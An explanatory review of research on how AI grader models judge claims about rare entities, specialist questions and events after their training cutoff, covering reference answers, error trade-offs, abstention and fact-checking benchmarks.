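# How AI graders handle obscure facts and events after their training cutoff

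## What an AI grader does with a claim it knows nothing about

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and then write text of their own, including answers to factual questions. Some of those answers are false, and people can check only a small part of them, so developers give much of the checking to other language models. A language model that judges whether another model's answer or claim is correct is a grader. (Much of the literature says "judge".)

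Unless someone supplies documents or a search tool, a grader can check a claim only against what it recalls from training. That is enough to check the capital of France, but it may not be enough for the founding year of a small provincial museum or an election held after the grader's training data ends. The grader can still return a verdict on such claims, and it can reject a true claim or accept one that another model made up.

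### What goes in, what comes out, and who uses it

*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists four inputs to a grader: the kind of evaluation (scoring one answer, comparing two or ranking several), the criteria, the text to evaluate and, optionally, a reference. The grader produces a result, an explanation and feedback for improving the text. When the criterion is factual accuracy, the result is often just a label such as "correct" or "incorrect".

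AI graders are most familiar from benchmarks, the standard sets of questions researchers use to compare models. For *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) collected more than 4 million responses from 13 models and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro mark them. Companies also use graders to monitor systems already in use. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which a team asks a second model whether the first one's output is good. Companies want this monitoring to give them an error rate for live traffic. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, for example, reports that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect, against 12.7% for the older o3.

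In training, the grader's verdicts determine the reward, a number that the training procedure uses to make some answers more likely and others less. Open-ended medical and scientific answers have no automatic checks, as *Judging the Judges* (2026) points out, so a grader applies a list of criteria instead. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the grader sees the question, the response and one criterion, and returns true or false. The reward is the total weight of the criteria marked true divided by the total of the positive weights, so a mistaken verdict on a factual criterion directly changes the reward.

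Much depends on whether the grader has the optional fourth input, a reference answer, which is a correct answer it can compare with the one under test. One question in *Head-to-Tail*, a benchmark by Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), is where the researcher Josef Kittler received his PhD. The correct answer is Cambridge, and OpenAI's GPT-4 answered Surrey. A grader given "University of Cambridge" can mark that wrong without knowing who Kittler is, because it only has to compare two short texts. Graders do this well. Sun, Xu and colleagues checked 840 such verdicts by hand and agreed with 98% of them.

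In reference-free grading, the grader has no reference answer, so it has to know about Kittler already or guess. The survey describes this as the method's drawback in fields where the model lacks the relevant knowledge. Kumar and colleagues tested something similar by giving three graders the same claims with and without the source documents. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the sources and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Using a more expensive grader did not close this gap, even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

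### Rare entities

A rare entity is a person, place, work or organisation that seldom appears in training data. Most entities are rare. Sun and colleagues sorted films, books, scholars and the contents of an encyclopedic database by popularity, then divided each list into a "head", "torso" and "tail" that each held a third of the total popularity. The head and torso contained very few entities, and more than 99.9% of films were in the tail.

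On a set of 18,171 questions, GPT-4 answered 40.3% correctly for the most popular entities (head), 33.4% for those of middling popularity (torso) and 19.0% for the least popular (tail). Part of the shortfall came from "unsure" replies, which the prompt allowed, but accuracy fell in the same pattern for other models of the time.

Those models are long out of date, but newer models also get fewer answers right as the facts become more obscure. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. In the most obscure tier, the median model answered about 8% correctly and the best answered 22–28%, some of that by luck. Li's explanation is that a model has to store each of these facts separately. It can work out a sum from general rules, but general knowledge only narrows the year a particular university opened to some 500 possibilities,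 and the model has to store about nine bits of information to pick the right one. Models can store roughly two to four bits per parameter (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts), and the facts that appear most often in the training text fill that space first. Across 100 models with published sizes, newer ones knew no more rare facts than older ones of the same size, to within the error of the estimate.

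Calderon and colleagues were more optimistic about how much models store. They tested whether a model could complete a fact when shown the Wikipedia passage leading up to it, and found that the strongest models had stored 95–98% of the facts in their set. The models had more trouble recalling those facts directly, especially obscure ones. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of pages but could produce only 63.3% of those without reasoning first, compared with 84.6% for the most-read fifth. Letting it reason before answering recovered many of the rest. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because all of Calderon's facts appear in Wikipedia, while Li's hardest tier includes computer scientists with 10 to 50 citations.

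A grader only has to recognise a correct answer, not produce it, and models seem able to recognise more facts than they can recall. In *LUMOS* (2026), models picked the right one of four options for 54% to 68% of entities that appeared once in their training data, where chance is 25%. Grading is harder than that test in one respect, because a grader usually sees a single claim and can't choose the most familiar of several options.

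A subject's obscurity is also an imperfect sign that a model knows little about it. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 covered more of the facts about popular entities than about obscure ones, but its statements about the popular ones were less often correct.

### The blurred training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing, and a post-cutoff claim is one whose truth depends on later events. Vendors usually publish the cutoff as a single month, which suggests that the data stops abruptly.

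*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests where a model's knowledge ends, using 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. There are about seven questions for each week, chosen so that nobody could have answered them reliably before the news broke. Pęzik and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 2 and ran an algorithm that finds sudden drops in the average. Of 35 models, 22 showed more than one drop. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Anthropic's published cutoff of January 2025 fits the second drop but gives no sign of the first. Pęzik and colleagues suspect that a main round of training ended in early 2023 and lighter updates followed. Refusals make the results harder to interpret, since a model may decline to answer about a period that its training data covers.

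Newer models' knowledge also fades gradually near the cutoff. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested financial facts month by month and found that Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy starts to fall in October 2025 and reaches its lowest level in June 2026. It reaches that level in March for market movements and in August for economic policy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reaches its lowest accuracy in June 2026, although its official cutoff is 30 April. For the older Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives a cutoff of February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for the training data as a whole.

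The date when a model's knowledge ends also depends on the type of question. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B has an official cutoff of December 2023, but its performance on the news questions in *LLMLagBench* drops in February and September 2023. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that it did no better than chance on monthly economic figures and share prices after mid-2021.

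A model's knowledge can also drop suddenly at its official cutoff. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), forecasting errors jump at the cutoffs of both models, September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2, while human forecasters found the questions on either side about equally hard. Even so, it is not safe to assume that a model is familiar with everything before its cutoff.

Asking a model where its knowledge ends does not give a reliable answer. Qian and colleagues let models mark each answer as known or guessed. Excluding facts that a simple guess would get right, GPT-5 answered 76% correctly but chose "I know this value" for only 38%. Llama 3.3 made the opposite error and still claimed to know values for up to seven quarters past the point where its accuracy had collapsed.

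### Two errors, and what strictness does to them

A grader can accept a claim, reject it, or abstain, for example by answering "not enough information". Since the claim can be true or false, there are six possible outcomes.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Grader abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | Correct | False rejection | No verdict |
| **Claim is false or invented** | False acceptance | Correct | No verdict |

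A grader's coverage is the share of claims it gives a verdict on. The base rate is the share of claims in a batch that are true, or the share that are false.

Suppose a grader sees 100 equally plausible claims and knows nothing about any of them. Eighty are true and 20 are invented. Because the grader can't tell the two kinds apart, it accepts both at the same rate. A lenient grader that accepts 90% of claims accepts 72 true ones and 18 invented ones. A strict grader that accepts 10% accepts 8 true ones and 2 invented ones. In both cases 80% of the accepted claims are true, which is the same share as with no grader at all. Strictness only changes the mix of errors. The strict grader accepts 2 invented claims instead of 18, but it rejects 72 true claims instead of 8.

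The same thing happens at any acceptance rate, as long as the rate is the same for true and invented claims. If a grader knew enough to accept 90% of the true claims and only 10% of the invented ones, it would accept 72 true claims and 2 invented ones, so 97% of the claims it accepted would be true. Signal detection theory, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies to AI overseers, distinguishes sensitivity, the ability to tell good from bad, from the criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem the overseer needs before it rejects. The lenient and strict graders both have zero sensitivity and differ only in their criterion.

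Plain accuracy makes the two graders look different in skill, though neither can tell true claims from invented ones. The lenient grader gives the right verdict on 74 claims and the strict one on 26, but with 20 true claims and 80 inventions the scores would swap. Balanced accuracy is 50% for both graders in either batch. For the same reason, it helps to report false acceptances as a share of the false items and false rejections as a share of the true ones, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) does.

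### When to abstain

A grader can avoid both false acceptances and false rejections by abstaining, but somebody then has to check the claim by other means or do without it. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is true, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be the losses from a false acceptance, a false rejection and an abstention. The expected loss is *a*(1 − *p*) from accepting the claim and *bp* from rejecting it. The grader should abstain when both exceed *c*, which happens when *p* lies between *c*/*b* and 1 − *c*/*a*.

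*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) traces the idea to a rule for character recognition that C. K. Chow published in 1957. If both errors carry a loss of 1, the range runs from *c* to 1 − *c*, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives it for two classes.

In the batch of 100 claims, *p* is 0.8 for every claim. If both errors carry a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is 0.2 for accepting a claim and 0.8 for rejecting it, so abstaining is best whenever its penalty is below 0.2. If that penalty is 0.1, abstaining on the whole batch gives a total of 10, compared with 20 for accepting everything, 26 for the lenient grader and 74 for the strict one. If a false acceptance instead carries a penalty of 5, as it might in medicine, the expected penalty for accepting a claim rises to 1.0 while the penalty for rejecting it stays at 0.8, so abstaining is best whenever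 its penalty is below 0.8. The strict grader now does better than the lenient one, with a total of 82 against 98, although it has no more information than before.

Recent work on graders scores errors and abstentions in the same way. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) adds the share of wrong verdicts to *c* times the share of abstentions, where *c* is the penalty for an abstention relative to an error. Removing the randomness from a Qwen grader's output lowered its wrong verdicts by 12.8 percentage points and raised its abstentions by 14.7 points. The study estimates that this trade is worthwhile unless *c* is above 0.87. *SIFT* (2026) examines the checking of models' written reasoning, with separate penalties for the two kinds of error and for abstention. It finds that abstaining on 40–50% of cases is best when the penalty for missed faults is high.

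The difficulty is estimating *p*. The example stipulates that it is 0.8, but a real grader with no knowledge of a claim has at best the base rate to go on, and it seldom has that. If it assumes that 95% of the claims are true, it will estimate the expected penalty for accepting each one at 0.05, accept all 100, and incur a total penalty of 20, when abstaining would have incurred 10. Because the rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*, there is interest in calibrating thresholds on claims with known answers.

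### What the grader still has to go on

Claims are rarely equally plausible in practice, so a grader can partly assess a claim it knows nothing about, for example by checking whether the answer is internally consistent. If an answer says a woman won a prize two years before she was born, the grader can tell there is an error without knowing who she is. A fabricated answer that doesn't contradict itself will still pass this check.

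Graders also respond to style, whether or not it has anything to do with truth. Kumar and colleagues describe a case in which style misled a grader. A user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system replied that the passages it had retrieved did not say. The reply was fluent and suitably cautious, and a grader given only this reply found no errors in three separate runs. The reply was false, because one of the passages gave a price range per square foot. The grader flagged the error when it was given the passages.

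A grader can also judge a claim by its general plausibility, meaning how well it fits the way such things usually go. In Qian and colleagues' data, repeating last month's value picks the right option for 47% of the numerical facts, and "unchanged" is the correct answer for 78% of the months of Federal Reserve rate decisions. A grader with no information about a given month could therefore score well by accepting every claim that little had changed. But it would then reject true reports of a change, which are the claims someone is most likely to want checked.

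An AI grader can favor a plausible wrong answer even when it has a reference answer. Pęzik and colleagues give the example of a question about when the boxer George Foreman died (21 March 2025). A model with an earlier cutoff may reply that Foreman is still alive, and a grader that has the correct date may still give that reply a high score because it sounds reasonable.

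## Specialist questions and rare entities: grading compared with what the grader can answer

If a grader needs stored knowledge to check a claim, it should grade less accurately on questions it can't answer itself. Researchers can test this by scoring a model's own answers to a set of questions, then having it grade other models' answers to the same questions. Graders are less reliable on the questions they get wrong. It is less certain how much of this comes from missing knowledge, because these questions may also be harder to grade for other reasons.

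### Finance questions that professionals wrote and marked

For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) recruited financial professionals to write 160 questions with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. This benchmark, BFF-Bench, covers accounting rules and calculations, such as how a two-year telephone lease affects year-end accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark whose reference answers came from GPT-4. They first corrected 15 of those 40 reference answers, which were wrong or relied on invalid reasoning.

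Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 responses. Three people marked each response and counted it as wrong if it contained any mistake. For the finance questions, the markers came from the same team of professionals. Five of the six models then graded the responses. Since people had marked each model's answers, the researchers knew which questions each grader could answer.

The table uses Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between experts and graders that saw one response at a time. If *o* is the observed share of matching verdicts and *e* is the share that chance would produce, kappa is (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). It is 1 when graders and experts always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce.

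| Grader | No reference, could answer | No reference, could not answer | Expert reference, could answer | Expert reference, could not answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

Without a reference answer, all five graders agreed less with the experts on questions the graders themselves had got wrong. The difference is within the margin of error for Yi, but GPT-4o's agreement fell from 0.46 to 0.16 (±0.14), little better than chance. When the graders were given the experts' reference answers, agreement on these questions rose to between 0.56 and 0.81. These models are all old now. Current ones can presumably answer more of the questions, but that doesn't make their verdicts on the rest more trustworthy.

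Good reference answers compensated for a grader's weaker knowledge. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. But when grading single responses, Qwen agreed with the experts more closely using their reference answers than GPT-4o did using its own answer or no reference at all.

Grading against its own answer helped GPT-4o only when that answer was right. When it had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response, kappa rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on the questions it could answer and fell from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it could not. A grader that compares other models' answers with its own wrong answer will tend to mark the correct ones wrong.

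### Is missing knowledge the cause?

Grading accuracy can differ between questions the grader can answer and questions it can't, even if knowledge plays no part in the grading. Models often get the same questions wrong, so most answers to the questions the grader can't answer are incorrect. A grader that accepted every answer would look accurate on the questions it could answer and inaccurate on the rest.

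Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, studied 11 graders on 21 tasks and found signs that graders do worse on questions they can't answer themselves. They scored the graders with F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3.1 405B scored 89% on questions it could answer and 33% on the others. But F1 also depends on the share of all answers that are correct, *s*. A grader that accepts every answer has an F1 of 2*s*/(1 + *s*), so it would also score 89% and 33% if 80% of the answers were correct on the questions Llama could answer and 20% on the others.

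Lin and colleagues found that most graders judged correct answers more accurately than incorrect ones, whether or not they could answer the question themselves. After controlling for whether the graded answer was correct, the researchers concluded that the link between answering a question correctly and grading it correctly is generally weak.

The finance study partly addresses this. In the version where graders chose between two responses, exactly one was correct, so a general readiness to accept answers couldn't affect their scores. GPT-4o's kappa was still far lower on questions it couldn't answer (0.30) than on those it could (0.78), and Phi 4's dropped from 0.67 to −0.08.

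However, those graders were marking some of their own responses. When a grader got a question wrong, one of the responses it marked was its own wrong answer, and Krumdick and colleagues found that graders accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) avoids this problem by having a large model compare two responses from a smaller one. The large model was less accurate on queries where it had been unable to fix a flawed response by itself.

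Errors in the labels can also distort the comparison. Many studies decide whether a model can answer a question by matching its answer against a list of accepted ones. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, had people check the facts in a sample from one such dataset and estimated that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect are factually right. A study using labels like these would count some questions as ones the grader can't answer, even though it answered them correctly. The finance study mostly avoids this problem because it used human markers.

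Difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation for graders' errors. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) sorted students' science answers into five levels of difficulty and found that graders' accuracy fell steadily from the easiest to the hardest. Some of that fall results from the method, which infers difficulty from the graders' own errors. But the hard cases included partly correct answers, which graders often marked as fully correct, and a grader could make that mistake even if it could answer the science question correctly.

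The best available control keeps the questions and responses the same and changes only whether the grader has a reference answer. In the finance study, a reference helped a great deal, and it wouldn't have helped much if the responses were simply too ambiguous to grade. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, ran a similar test on 12 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. With the official answer, six graders' scores had a reliability of 0.888, where 1 means the choice of grader makes no difference. Without it, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. Removing the detailed marking criteria but keeping the official answer had no measurable effect.

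The reference has to be correct and written for the question being graded. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the graders in the finance study averaged a kappa of 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference from another question and 0.69 with the experts' reference. When the researchers edited the reference to be wrong, kappa fell to 0.21, although graders occasionally overruled it.

Even with this control, the cause of the improvement is unclear. The telephone lease question requires an accounting rule and several steps of arithmetic, and the reference answer supplies both, so the improvement could come from either. A model may also fail to use knowledge it has when grading. *S2J* (2025) found that models with stronger problem-solving skills are better graders, but that models often misjudge answers to problems they can solve.

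A grader's failure to answer a question is a useful warning about its verdicts, but the share of the gap that comes from missing knowledge is still unknown. A cleaner experiment would train a grader on the missing facts and have it grade the same responses again, which none of these studies did.

### Good averages can hide bad verdicts

Suppose a grader can answer 68% of a set of questions, as GPT-4o could with BFF-Bench. If its verdicts are right 90% of the time on those questions and 50% of the time on the rest, its overall accuracy is 77%. On an easier set, where it can answer 90% of the questions, its accuracy rises to 86%, although its verdicts are still right only half the time on the questions it can't answer. A team that tests its grader on fairly easy questions will measure 86% accuracy and may then rely on the grader for hard ones.

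An average can also look right because errors cancel out. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, wrote 755 questions about perovskite solar cells and computed the answers from records of 45,441 experimental devices. Some questions concern a single paper, while others require the median efficiency of a group of devices or the number of papers that meet a condition. A grader is unlikely to have memorised figures like these. Six systems that used the same Qwen model but found information in different ways produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct.

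Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 graded the answers using the passages each system had retrieved, but without the correct figures. It estimated the systems' overall accuracy at 20.8%, close to the true value of about 20.4%. But out of every 1,000 answers, it rejected 68 of the roughly 204 correct ones and accepted 71 of the 796 wrong ones. The estimate was close only because these errors happened to nearly cancel out. Without the passages, the grader did about as well, rejecting 31% of correct answers and accepting 11% of wrong ones.

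Grading errors weren't spread evenly across the systems. The system that queried the database directly got 52.6% of its answers right, but Claude, grading without passages or correct figures, estimated its accuracy at 66.4%. Claude accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers, compared with 6–11% for the systems that searched the text of papers. Smaller graders made a worse mistake. Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of the wrong answers from the system that looked nothing up, and ranked it first of the six although its true accuracy was 4.2%.

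A wrong answer to a single-paper question in a specialist field can look right. A paper on solar cells usually reports results for control devices and early versions as well as for its best cell. A system may answer with one of those other figures, which is real and plausible but doesn't answer the question. Claude accepted 35% of the wrong answers to single-paper questions when it had only the question and the answer.

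Graders with no reference answer are often too lenient. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) tested graders in three languages, first on what they knew about the task and then on how their verdicts changed when given a reference answer. Without one, the graders tended to give credit for incorrect answers. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in the most extreme cases, and where people had marked the same answers, the reversals generally agreed with them. Lin and colleagues, using a different measure of leniency, found that their graders overestimated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points on average.

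Claude's 31% false rejections on solar cells show that graders aren't always generous. Graders that agree with a human about equally often can also differ in strictness. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of financial language models, a DeepSeek grader agreed with a human marker on 91.4% of verdicts and Claude Sonnet 5 agreed on 90.0%. When they disagreed with the human marker, DeepSeek tended to be stricter and Claude more lenient. Replacing DeepSeek with Claude raised the tested models' scores by 4 to 15 points. Only one person marked the answers, so it is hard to say which grader was more accurate.

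Kranti and Vajjala recommend testing a grader on a sample of questions with reference answers before using it to grade without them. This test reveals the direction of the grader's bias, but it won't save much expert labour where graders are weakest. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

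### Comparisons with experts in law, physics and health

Giving the grader a reference answer works less well for judging long professional writing. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. The exam has 50 multiple-choice questions on the law and a two-hour practical part in which candidates write a judgment on a case.

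All three models did reasonably well on the exam's multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part. The official examining committee marked the written judgments, and an AI grader's grades often differed from the committee's. Karp and colleagues describe the AI grading as comparison with a reference answer, so a missing reference answer probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Three models taking one exam is too small a sample to estimate how often such graders go wrong.

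Shorter legal answers are easier to grade. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, an AI grader agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. It rejected 15% of the answers the raters accepted and accepted 3% of those they rejected. Some of the answers it wrongly rejected were accurate but left out details. The raters were two of the researchers, who worked from official answers and the relevant legal texts. Their verdicts may differ from those of practising lawyers.

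How well AI models mark physics depends strongly on the form of the answer. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, compared several models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with human markers. On 1,151 exam and textbook questions, the models made smaller errors when given the official solution and larger ones when given a false solution. On 55 scripts of five short essays each, the models ranked the scripts in an order almost unrelated to the human ranking. Neither marking guidance nor examples of marked work helped. The models' difficulty with essays is therefore unlikely to come from missing facts that a reference could supply.

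There is less evidence from health care. Krumdick and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Szymanski and colleagues that compared GPT-4 with professionals in dietetics and mental health on 25 questions and found only moderate agreement.

### Rare entities

Specialist questions are often hard to reason about, whereas questions about rare entities are usually simple but hard to answer because few people have written about the subject. Few studies break down a grader's accuracy by how well known an entity is, so most conclusions are inferred from two findings: models answer fewer questions about rare entities correctly, and graders are less reliable on questions they can't answer.

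Yue and Vance (2026) come closest to a direct measurement in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They asked models to name the capitals of 65 countries that exist today and 270 that no longer do, and had graders mark the answers. The questions all have the same wording and require no reasoning, which removes one of the rival explanations that complicate the finance results. Each grader estimated the probability that an answer was correct, and the researchers set the acceptance threshold high enough that the grader accepted only 35% of a model's answers to a broader set of questions. At that threshold, the graders accepted 54–92% of correct answers about present-day countries but only 13–45% of correct answers about former ones.

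Lack of knowledge doesn't fully explain why the graders rejected correct answers about former states. One grader gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because its threshold was 0.98. Slightly lower confidence about one kind of entity was enough to cause many false rejections. At a threshold of 0.5, the same grader accepted 70–80% of all answers, many of them wrong.

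Combining several graders doesn't solve this, because they tend to reject the same correct answers. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity, Yue and Vance found that when one of four graders rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76–88% of the time.

Former states are an imperfect stand-in for rare entities. Some are well known, such as the Roman Empire. Others, such as the Ottoman Empire, had more than one capital, so a grader may have reason for doubt even if it has seen the name thousands of times.

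In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol gave complete answers, by human marking, to only about 37% of the paper's questions on little-known facts, yet as a grader it agreed with people on 90–93% of verdicts. Judging whether an answer is complete normally requires a list of what it should contain. If the grader had such a list, it was comparing two texts, and the agreement is weak evidence of how well it grades from stored knowledge.

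Popularity doesn't affect every model's knowledge in the same way. *Beyond Questions* grouped entities by the number of statements about them in Wikidata, a public database of facts. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share of correct statements rose from 37% for the least popular entities to 48% for the most popular. For Llama 4 Scout, it stayed between 43% and 46%, and the model covered only about 9% of the known facts at every level of popularity. If grading accuracy depends on recall, a grader based on DeepSeek V3.2 would do worse on rare entities than on popular ones, while one based on Llama 4 Scout would do about equally badly at every level.

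The drop may be larger for rare entities than for finance, because a grader can check a lease calculation by redoing the arithmetic but can't work out where an obscure scholar studied. It could also be smaller, because models can recognise some facts that they can't recall. A direct test would have graders mark true and invented claims about entities of known popularity, without reference answers, and would report false rejections and false acceptances separately for each level of popularity.

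## Claims from before and after the training cutoff

An entity's popularity is hard to measure, but nearly every news claim has a date, so researchers can compare a model's verdicts on claims from before and after its training cutoff. Professional fact-checkers have already ruled on most of the claims in these studies, and the models usually judge them without looking anything up. A grader does the same job when it checks another model's answer about recent news.

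In some studies, graders do worse on claims from after their training cutoff, as expected, but in others they do better. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the older and newer claims that are unrelated to what the grader knows.

### GPT-4o gets worse in two studies and better in a third

*RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on about 6,000 claims, let them answer "Unknown", and compared claims from before 2024 with claims from 2025. Each F1 score in the table is the average of the F1 for true claims and the F1 for false claims, so a grader that guesses can expect 50% at most. The correlation between verdicts and the truth is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses.

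| Model | F1, before 2024 | F1, 2025 | Correlation, before 2024 | Correlation, 2025 | "Unknown", before 2024 | "Unknown", 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.9% | 64.4% | 0.47 | 0.29 | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 70.1% | 48.7% | 0.41 | −0.02 | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69.8% | 54.2% | 0.40 | 0.09 | 8.3% | 19.3% |
| Moonshot-V1 | 68.6% | 51.6% | 0.38 | 0.18 | 6.9% | 13.5% |
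| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.9% | 45.4% | 0.36 | −0.07 | 8.3% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.4% | 48.5% | 0.33 | 0.00 | 10.8% | 29.3% |
| Qwen-Plus | 64.8% | 51.9% | 0.30 | 0.04 | 11.1% | 20.5% |

GPT-4o, whose training data ends in late 2023, did no better than guessing on the 2025 claims. It abstained nearly four times as often as on the earlier claims, but still gave a verdict on 71% of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most accurate in both periods, and its accuracy fell the least. Yang and colleagues attribute its strong results partly to its recent release. They used the same two periods for every model, so the 2025 claims were further past the cutoff for some models than for others.

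*CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by dividing 20,435 Chinese claims at each model's own cutoff. Average accuracy was 77.3% on the earlier claims and 70.4% on the later ones. GPT-4o's accuracy dropped from 86.2% to 76.2%.

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 61,514 claims in 30 languages. GPT-4o was more accurate on claims from after its training cutoff (80.5%) than on claims from before it (72.6%), and so was the older GPT-3.5 (79.8% after, 66.1% before). *The Perils & Promises of Fact-checking with Large Language Models* (Quelle and Bovet, 2023) found no sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

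Training that ended before an election can't teach a model about it, so something else must explain the improvement. Saju and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have kept training its models after the official cutoff, that some new claims concern old events, and that models may be responding to a claim's wording. GPT-4o also returned no verdict on 43% of all claims. If it returned no verdict on more of the difficult claims after its cutoff, its accuracy on the rest could have risen even though it had less relevant information.

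### What else changes at the cutoff

The ratio of true to false claims changes after the cutoff. In *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking*, Fontana, Corso and colleagues (2025) sampled 25 true and 25 false claims for each year from 2013 to 2023. For 2024 they used 500 claims, but could find only 30 true ones. The Llama and Mistral models they tested had a lower F1 for true claims in 2024 than in earlier years, and a higher F1 for false claims. The models seem too ready to reject new claims.

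The difference could also come from the ratio of true to false claims, which affects F1. A grader that accepts 70% of true claims and rejects 70% of false ones, whatever their date, has an F1 of 0.70 for both kinds when half the claims are true. With 30 true claims and 470 false ones, it accepts 21 of the true claims and 141 of the false. Its F1 falls to 0.22 for true claims and rises to 0.81 for false ones, though it still accepts and rejects claims at the same rates. Comparing the share of true claims that the models rejected in each period would be a better test.

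The ratio of false to true claims may also have raised the models' scores in the multilingual study. Its claims up to 2020 come from an older dataset and the later ones from a feed of published fact-checks. Fact-checkers mostly pick claims that turn out to be false (90% of the claims in Fontana's full English collection were), so a model inclined to answer "false" will do well on such a feed. But the newer claims were apparently easier for some other reason too. For GPT-3.5, Saju and colleagues estimated that the odds of a correct verdict rose by about 10% with each later year, after allowing for the claim's language, style and fact-checking label.

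The subject matter of the claims can also change. About 42% of the claims in *RealFactBench* came with a picture. When GPT-4o judged those claims without the picture, it had an F1 of 50.9% and answered "Unknown" 36% of the time, close to its results on the 2025 claims. If more of the 2025 claims depended on pictures, some of the fall in the table is unrelated to the training cutoff.

A small quiz in *CANDY* controls for this better than the larger comparisons do. It had 70 questions from before November 2023 and 70 from after, with ten on each of seven topics in each period. GPT-4o got 78% of the earlier questions right and 71% of the later ones. The later questions were no harder for people working without help. Elementary school students scored 58% on the earlier questions and 62% on the later ones, and master's students scored 73% on both. But GPT-4o's drop of seven percentage points is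 only about five questions out of 70, so it could easily be chance.

### New claims about old facts

Some claims published after the cutoff can be checked without recent knowledge. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collects 901 claims published in the last three months of 2025. One, that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, is true but describes an event in Scarborough in 2022. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the US Senate in 2028. A model can reject this from his birth year, 2006, and the rule that senators must be at least 30.

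To estimate how common such claims are, He and colleagues asked six models to write a fact-checking article about each claim from memory. They used three measures of similarity to compare the evidence in each article with the evidence in the professional fact-checkers' article. Between 17.1% (GPT-5.2) and 29.3% (Qwen3.5-122B) of the claims passed the threshold on all three measures, so the model may have been able to check those claims from memory.

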